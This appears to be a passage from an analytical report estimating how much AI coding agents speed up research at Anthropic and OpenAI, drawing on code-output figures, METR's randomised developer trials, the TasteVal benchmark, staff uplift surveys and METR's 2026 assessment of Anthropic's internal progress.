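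If AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly, much of the eightfold increase is routine code, which is worth less per line, and the estimated labour uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. All these estimates exclude any help from AI outside coding. If AI made the rest of the job even 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83 estimate would rise to 3.22.

### Objections to the estimate

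The most obvious problem is that AI writes longer code. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI assistance, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is that Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same function. On that estimate, Anthropic's real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

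Kwa replies that most of the recent rise in output, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, should be real rather than the result of wordier code. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer Claude models don't seem much wordier. This argument is fairly convincing, though Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

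It is harder to say how much of the new code matters. At METR, Kwa sees people generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so they can't count as four years of research saved.

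Several readers pressed this point. One suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers without advancing research. The same reader noted that a high line count is easy to notice and admire, so people may drift towards writing more code, though Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for this. A developer who works with agents reported testing far more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

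The deeper objection is to Kwa's assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they do, an eightfold increase in code implies that the code is useful. A sceptic could instead start from the premise that code can't replace thinking that well, and conclude that researchers are producing too much of it. One of Kwa's METR colleagues suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives a labour uplift of 1.6.

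Kwa's own central estimate of the labour uplift is about 2.5. Kwa converts this into a research speed-up with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for 55% and computing power for 45%. Raising 2.5 to the power 0.55 gives 1.66, so eight times the code would make research about 66% faster with the same chips. The sceptic's estimate of 1.6 gives a speed-up of about 30%. On this formula, a lab would need a labour uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. Kwa's estimates are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall rate of progress.

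OpenAI's later data show the same kind of gap between code and research. In November 2026, the company published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which tracks lines of code and experiments separately. In a LessWrong comment, Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) read the charts as showing roughly eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments need chips and people to decide which are worth running, so a shortage of either would produce this pattern. Each experiment may also have become larger or better chosen.

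### How far apart the labs were

The main figures, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google (Sundar Pichai) | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code written by Claude |
| April 2025 | Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | 20–30% | Estimated share of code in its repositories |
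| Until August 2025 | OpenAI | Under 10% | Average employee's tokens spent on Codex |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Over 50% | Average engineer's use of OpenAI products that went to Codex |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines written by Claude |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times | Merged lines per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | 3.1 | Days of agent time per day of human labour in research |
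| November 2026 | OpenAI, as read by Grendel1209 | About 8 times | Lines of code per contributor |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), far below the share of Anthropic's code that it writes. At OpenAI, too, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced in August.

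Anthropic seems to have adopted agents slightly before OpenAI. Its code output was already climbing during 2025, while most OpenAI staff still preferred ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers had switched to agents by December. If the two eightfold figures are comparable, OpenAI reached that level in November 2026, about half a year after Anthropic did in the second quarter. They may not be comparable, since the companies probably used different baselines and groups of staff.

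The bottlenecks limit how much half a year matters, even when agent use doubles every month or so. If Anthropic's code output had grown by twice as large a factor as OpenAI's for six months, its research would have run about 21% faster by Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas, assuming equal computing power. At a starting rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would add about 1.5 points to Anthropic's position against OpenAI, which is within the error on a single model's score.

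We can't tell from Google's early figure when its engineers moved from accepting suggestions to handing over whole tasks, so the comparison is between the other two labs. But agents spread far beyond those two. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A test of lead amplification should therefore start around the end of 2025. Coding agents probably contributed little to gaps that opened before then, and any head start since then lasted only months.

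## Randomised trials of AI assistance

A randomised controlled trial can measure how long the same work would have taken without AI, which counts of code and agent hours can't show. People or tasks are assigned at random to have AI or not, so the two groups are otherwise alike. There are too few frontier labs to randomise whole labs, so the trials study individual developers and researchers, most of whom work outside those labs.

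### The first company trials

The earliest experiments found large gains on small tasks. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56% faster. A year later, Elise Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speed-up in a trial at Google. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that both experiments used artificial tasks, and that the web server probably resembled much of the AI's training code.

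A larger set of experiments followed 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. On average, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers got most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers with Copilot made 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to a shared codebase, so developers can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

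These results provide little evidence about the labs of 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that research from this period tested code-completion and conversational tools rather than agents. The weak results for senior developers are another reason for caution, since frontier labs employ many of them.

### METR's trial of early-2025 AI

METR wanted to study real tasks and measure an outcome that developers couldn't inflate. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on projects they already contributed to. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

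Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting up the work couldn't make AI look better. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and a task took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, its use was optional, and developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

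METR measured the effect as the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

METR estimated that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and METR's estimate corrects for this.

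Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts were even further from predicting the slowdown, with 34 economists forecasting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists a cut of 38%. The developers did predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after many hours of using it, so an engineer's sense of being faster is poor evidence of a speed-up.

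### Explanations for the slowdown

METR's staff watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled developers' activity at roughly ten-second intervals. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen.

METR then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

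Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but METR found a similar slowdown among them, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It also found evidence against other explanations, such as outdated models and cheating. The evidence was unclear on ten more, including that people who rely heavily on AI had avoided the trial. With 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

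The result applies only partly to frontier labs. Like the developers in the trial, lab engineers work on a large main codebase that they know well. But researchers also write a lot of new code for experiments that they may run once and throw away, and METR expected that AI could bring substantial gains on small new projects. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI was not yet speeding up expert work on mature software, but weaker evidence about research code.

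### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and warns readers not to trust them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
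|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates changed sign, but both new intervals include zero. The returning developers are the better comparison with the first trial. The change from +19% to −18% suggests that the tools improved a lot in half a year, though only ten developers returned.

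The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half of their work. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand (METR, 2026). One developer admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

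A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up, though it thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing.

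Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on a task, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents. METR has since tried to separate speed (the difference in how long tasks take) from value, which depends on whether anyone wanted the result.

### Coding agents outside the labs in 2026

Most programmers had already adopted coding agents, so in March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't. It randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

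The 14% is the effect of giving people free access to Claude Code, which is smaller than the effect of using it because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, for example, 42% of those with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. But if the pattern lasts, it roughly fits Amdahl's law.

Non-randomised studies of software companies found similar results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and GitHub's rival agent spread through the company. It estimates that engineers who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the gain lasted through all four months. These engineers already had Copilot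 in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools. The authors work at Microsoft, and engineers who choose to adopt agents may differ from those who don't in ways the estimate doesn't account for.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the different dates on which 718 firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Developers wrote code more productively with agents, but the firms' software output rose by less because colleagues had to check the code. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Frontier labs could face the same bottleneck, though a lab can more easily skip reviews for code that only runs an experiment.

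*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviews this literature and counts 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five. The paper concludes that AI assistants can help, but that no simple figure holds across settings. A 24% gain at Microsoft is therefore a poor guide to the gain at OpenAI.

### What a better model is worth

Most trials compare people working with AI to people working without it, but frontier labs all have AI. Lead amplification depends on how much faster people work with the best model than with a slightly weaker one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment closer to this question. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (gave an already trained model some extra training). METR randomly assigned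 participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. This design avoids the problem that spoiled the second trial, because participants can't hold back tasks and none of them has to work without AI.

People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If a lab's whole research staff became 1.8 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that its research would go about 38% faster with the same chips. At a base rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lab would gain about 5 points a year on a rival that still had only Opus 4.6.

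This figure is probably too high for real competition between labs. The pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best, and much of a research job is less well defined. A rival lab would also improve its own model during the year. But the result is evidence against the idea that small differences between models hardly matter once every lab has a capable agent.

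### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Even if AI speeds up coding, a lab must still wait for experiments to finish. AI could reduce the wait by choosing better experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding on eight new tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and training models to resist harmful prompts.

In each run, a "Researcher" describes an experiment in words, and a separate "Coder" writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a model or a person. Each run ends after using a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

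The human researchers were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt became the standard, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

The score is a compute multiplier:

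compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the chip time a human expert needs to reach a result, divided by the chip time the model needs to match it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

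The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a multiplier of only 0.14, so the best expert could match it with about a seventh of the chip time. A lab that had let Opus 4.5 choose its experiments would have wasted most of its chip time. If the multiplier doubled every three months in the period leading up to Opus 5.5, the best public models probably matched the experts around the middle of 2026.

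TasteVal also estimates that, since the end of 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly the 4.7-point gap between the two hypothetical labs. If AI chose all their experiments, the leader would get about twice as much out of each chip as the follower, and by Greenblatt's formula its research would run about 37% faster. If the doubling takes 8.8 points, the upper end of the interval, its research would run 18% faster. Either difference would soon be visible in benchmark scores.

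### Doubts about TasteVal

Those percentages are valid only if AI runs the whole research programme and skill in experiments on one chip carries over to experiments on thousands. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves call such extrapolations naive. They calculate that better taste could make algorithmic progress self-sustaining in a fully automated lab. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, progress would be self-sustaining only under favourable assumptions.

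The acceleration also depends on the measure used. Measured by the quality of the final result rather than the speed of reaching it, model performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear change in pace. One likely reason is that scores climb steeply early in a run and then flatten, so a model with a slightly better final result may pass the expert's final score much sooner. The compute multiplier is the right measure for a lab that is short of chips, but it makes progress look more dramatic than the final results do.

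Real research rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Unlike the best human experts, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. None of 540 model submissions contained a new invention, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, which suggests that the tasks mostly reward skilful use of known methods.

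TasteVal also leaves out the choice of research problem, which is hard to test because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers would agree with its answers only 77% of the time. AI seems to be weaker at this part of research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but did much worse on concrete approaches. As long as people choose the problems, a lab with better AI may run better experiments on the wrong question.

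When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, and a run cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the gain is real, a lab that is behind but has more money could offset a rival's short lead by letting its model think for longer.

### When amplification could first have begun

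Frontier labs use their own models before release and build tools around them, so their gains from AI could begin some months before anyone outside can measure them. Trials of outsiders using public tools may therefore date the start of these gains too late. The trials also measure work on single tasks, not how a lab divides its chips or decides what to build next, and they don't compare one lab with another.

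Even so, the trials make early amplification unlikely. In the first half of 2025, AI slowed experts working on mature code, so a lab with slightly better AI can't have gained much from it. METR later estimated that the returning developers spent 18% less time per task, which means they coded 1.22 times as fast. If half of a researcher's time goes to code, Kwa's simple formula gives a labour uplift of 1.10, which Greenblatt's formula converts to research about 6% faster. A lab with such tools would gain only 0.8 index points a year on a rival with no AI. At the favourable end of METR's interval, 38% less time, it would gain about 2 points a year. The true effect may be larger because of the missing tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both using AI, so the difference in what they gained from it must have been smaller than the effect of having it.

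Better coding agents could therefore have started to widen a lab's lead around the start of 2026, while AI that was better at choosing experiments could have done so only from about the middle of the year. Because models take months to train and release, an advantage in coding agents at the start of 2026 would hardly have affected published benchmark scores before the spring or summer. Most of any effect from AI-chosen experiments would appear in models released at the end of 2026 or later.

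## Surveys of lab staff

Outsiders can't run trials on models that a lab hasn't released, but the lab can ask its own staff how much those models help. Anthropic has done so several times since August 2025, and its staff's estimates of labour uplift rose from about 1.5 to about 4 over that period. By November 2026 there were informal reports of 12. The size of the increase is uncertain because the respondents and questions changed between surveys.

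### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. They said they used it in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive on average (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%. One in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

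Staff answering Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had to estimate from memory what share of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier, choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide. They also had to give their names, which may have discouraged some from reporting that the company's product didn't help them.

Anthropic's next figures were much higher, mainly because it asked different people. In November 2025, it had 18 technical staff spend more than two hours testing Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. Most of them were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The median gain was 100% and the mean was 220%, which correspond to uplifts of 2 and 3.2.

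In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and deliberately included staff who weren't heavy users. The median was again 2x, but the mean was 2.5x, lower than in the earlier survey even though the model was newer, because the sample contained fewer enthusiasts. Individual answers ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. Without the 700% answer, the mean gain would have been about 115% instead of 152%.

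The figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, who were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the question it asked or how long people spent answering. He guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, and suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic later gave more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

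The highest figure comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who mentions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. It is unclear how many people said this or what question they were answering. Cotra notes that 12 is close to a separate estimate of 10, based on the company's overall pace, but calls that estimate very uncertain.

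| Date | Who answered | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, as recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 (mean) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 people | 1.5 (mean) |
| November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | 2 (median), 3.2 (mean) |
| February 2026 | 16 staff in a wider range of jobs | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| March 2026 | About 130 staff, on Slack | About 4 |
| November 2026, reported by Cotra | Unknown | About 12 |

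### METR's criticism of the February survey

Anthropic used the February survey mainly to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. In its risk report that month, it concluded that the model could not, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

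METR objected to the small sample and the coarse answer options. Staff had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

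The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers, because employees could easily guess which answer would be convenient for the company. The title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards that Anthropic would have to adopt if its models became capable enough. Employees read in the first line that their answers would help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached that point. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

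Of the 16, however, two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three thought it probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify their views. METR thought this could bias the results, although it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. Anthropic had good reasons to check, since several of the five had also reported very little uplift or doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks.

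Anthropic then announced that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumes the correction. In the next survey of this kind, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic didn't follow up with respondents. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had followed up.

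METR's criticism applies less directly to the uplift figures, which came from a different question, but the same 16 people answered both questions. The framing gave them a reason to understate the model's abilities. Self-reports usually overstate productivity gains, as they did in METR's early-2025 trial, and nobody knows which bias was larger in this survey.

METR also argued that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing any researcher, for instance, if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Such partial automation would be enough to widen a leading lab's advantage, so a survey about replacing researchers could miss this effect.

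### One person's uplift and a lab's progress

Even an accurate answer of 4 is ambiguous. Greenblatt points out that it could mean AI is as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast. It could also mean AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because large teams are hard to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, in which case the figure may include a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do without it.

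In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this comes to about 16% of everything they did. If they were producing 1.5 times as much as before, these extra tasks, such as dashboards and small fixes, made up about half of the increase.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, recruited mostly through GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts. To measure value, METR asked, for example, how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of them working without AI their team would need to replace them. The median uplift in value was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while the median uplift in speed was 3. METR suspects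 that Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed. If their answers overstate value by the same proportion, an uplift of 4 in speed would correspond to an uplift in value of between 1.9 and 2.7. That range includes Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code output.

Some of METR's respondents were clearly too optimistic. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

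Agents can save very large amounts of time on the tasks people give them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff in January 2026. It compared the time people spent on each task with a language model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the author believed the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The informal reports of 12-fold gains at Anthropic might likewise describe the tasks that staff hand to Claude rather than their whole job.

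A team's output can rise much less than its members' productivity. Suppose a team's engineers can build 10 experiments a week and its lead has time to review 12. If agents make the engineers four times as fast, they can build 40, but the lead can still review only 12, so the team's output rises by 20%. In a survey, the engineers would truthfully report that they work four times as fast. The bottleneck might not last, because the team could train more reviewers or skip some reviews.

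Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling what each person gets done would not double the rate of progress, because the supply of computing power stays the same and improvements get harder to find. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 4 makes research 2.15 times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which better assistants don't enlarge, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3, rather than the 3.5 that Kwa calculated for research alone.

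In the same system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of around 40, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt expects an uplift of 40 to do much more than double progress. Depending on who is right, the same survey result could mean that a lab is close to doubling its pace or nowhere near it.

Dario Amodei's estimates were lower than his staff's. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. If Amodei meant the company's overall progress, Greenblatt's formula implies a labour uplift of about 1.5, while the median employee surveyed that month reported 2. By the same formula, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, more than the doubling METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data in November.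 These two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Whether other labs gain as much

The surveys suggest that research at Anthropic has sped up. The typical answer rose from 1.5 in an August 2025 survey of 132 people to 4 in a March 2026 poll of 130. Changes in the samples can explain some of the increase, but both samples were fairly broad, and only a very large change in how people answered could explain all of it.

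The surveys help much less in comparing one lab with another. Of the earlier surveys of this kind that METR listed in May 2026, only Anthropic's covered the staff of a frontier lab, so the list had no figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or any Chinese lab. OpenAI has reported its researchers' use of agents in tokens, running time and cost, which can't be converted into an uplift.

METR's own survey is the nearest thing to a comparison with Anthropic's rivals, although most of its respondents probably didn't work for them. Respondents recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025 and reported 2 in March 2026, so people using public tools also thought they were speeding up. Their median uplift in speed was 3, not far below the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in the same month with a better, unreleased model. If a rival lab's true uplift was 3 and Anthropic's was 4, Anthropic's overall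 progress would be about 13% faster. At a base rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic would gain less than 2 points a year on the rival, which is within the error on a single model's score.

A survey could in principle detect such a difference before it showed up in benchmark scores. By a rough calculation, 16 people at each lab would be too few to distinguish an uplift of 3 from one of 4, but 130 would be enough, if answers at both labs varied as much as in Anthropic's February survey. Greenblatt wants a third party to survey several companies in a standard way, and METR has offered to help labs run its questionnaire. METR also suggests asking managers, who may judge their colleagues' gains more realistically than the colleagues do.

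Comparing labs by the uplift their staff report would be fair only if staff at each lab misjudged it by about the same amount, and METR's survey suggests they may not. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group surveyed. METR's best guess is that they lowered their estimates because they knew how badly developers in its trial had misjudged their own speed. Two labs with equally good models could likewise report different gains because one has more sceptical staff.

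## Internal data from Anthropic and OpenAI

Lead amplification is a claim about how fast a lab's models improve, which surveys of how much faster people feel don't measure. In November 2026, two publications gave outsiders a detailed look at the pace of improvement inside frontier labs. METR assessed Anthropic using the company's internal data, and OpenAI released a record of how well its base models predict text. Progress had sped up at both labs, about four months apart, but the measures differ too much to show which lab gained more.

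### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest study yet of how AI affects a frontier lab's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

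METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by the day most employees got access to them. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

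That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

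### What happens when other companies' models are included

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR treats the difference as a measurement problem, because adding other companies' models changes the index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is, and so can change the distances between Anthropic's own models. The two figures therefore don't by themselves show that Anthropic sped up more than the industry as a whole.

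METR offers two possible explanations for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the climb since October 2025 looks steeper than it was and 1.4 is more accurate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and distort the comparison. The more accurate figure would then be 1.9.

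Which reading is right matters a lot for a test of lead amplification. Suppose that AECI points are worth about the same as points on the public index, and that a rival is still improving at 14 points a year. The rival would then lose between 5 and 6 points a year relative to Anthropic if Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.4, and almost 13 if the factor was 1.9.

### One jump or a steeper climb

Anthropic's scores may also have risen in a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time step up and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's figures gave this view some support in the spring. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

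The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, because the newest of them continue the steep climb. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But they don't rule out a jump combined with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

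Mythos models are a new, more capable family above Anthropic's Opus models. Introducing such a family gives a lab a one-time jump, which a rival with enough chips can later make too. A steeper slope adds to the lab's lead every month, as long as the rival improves more slowly.

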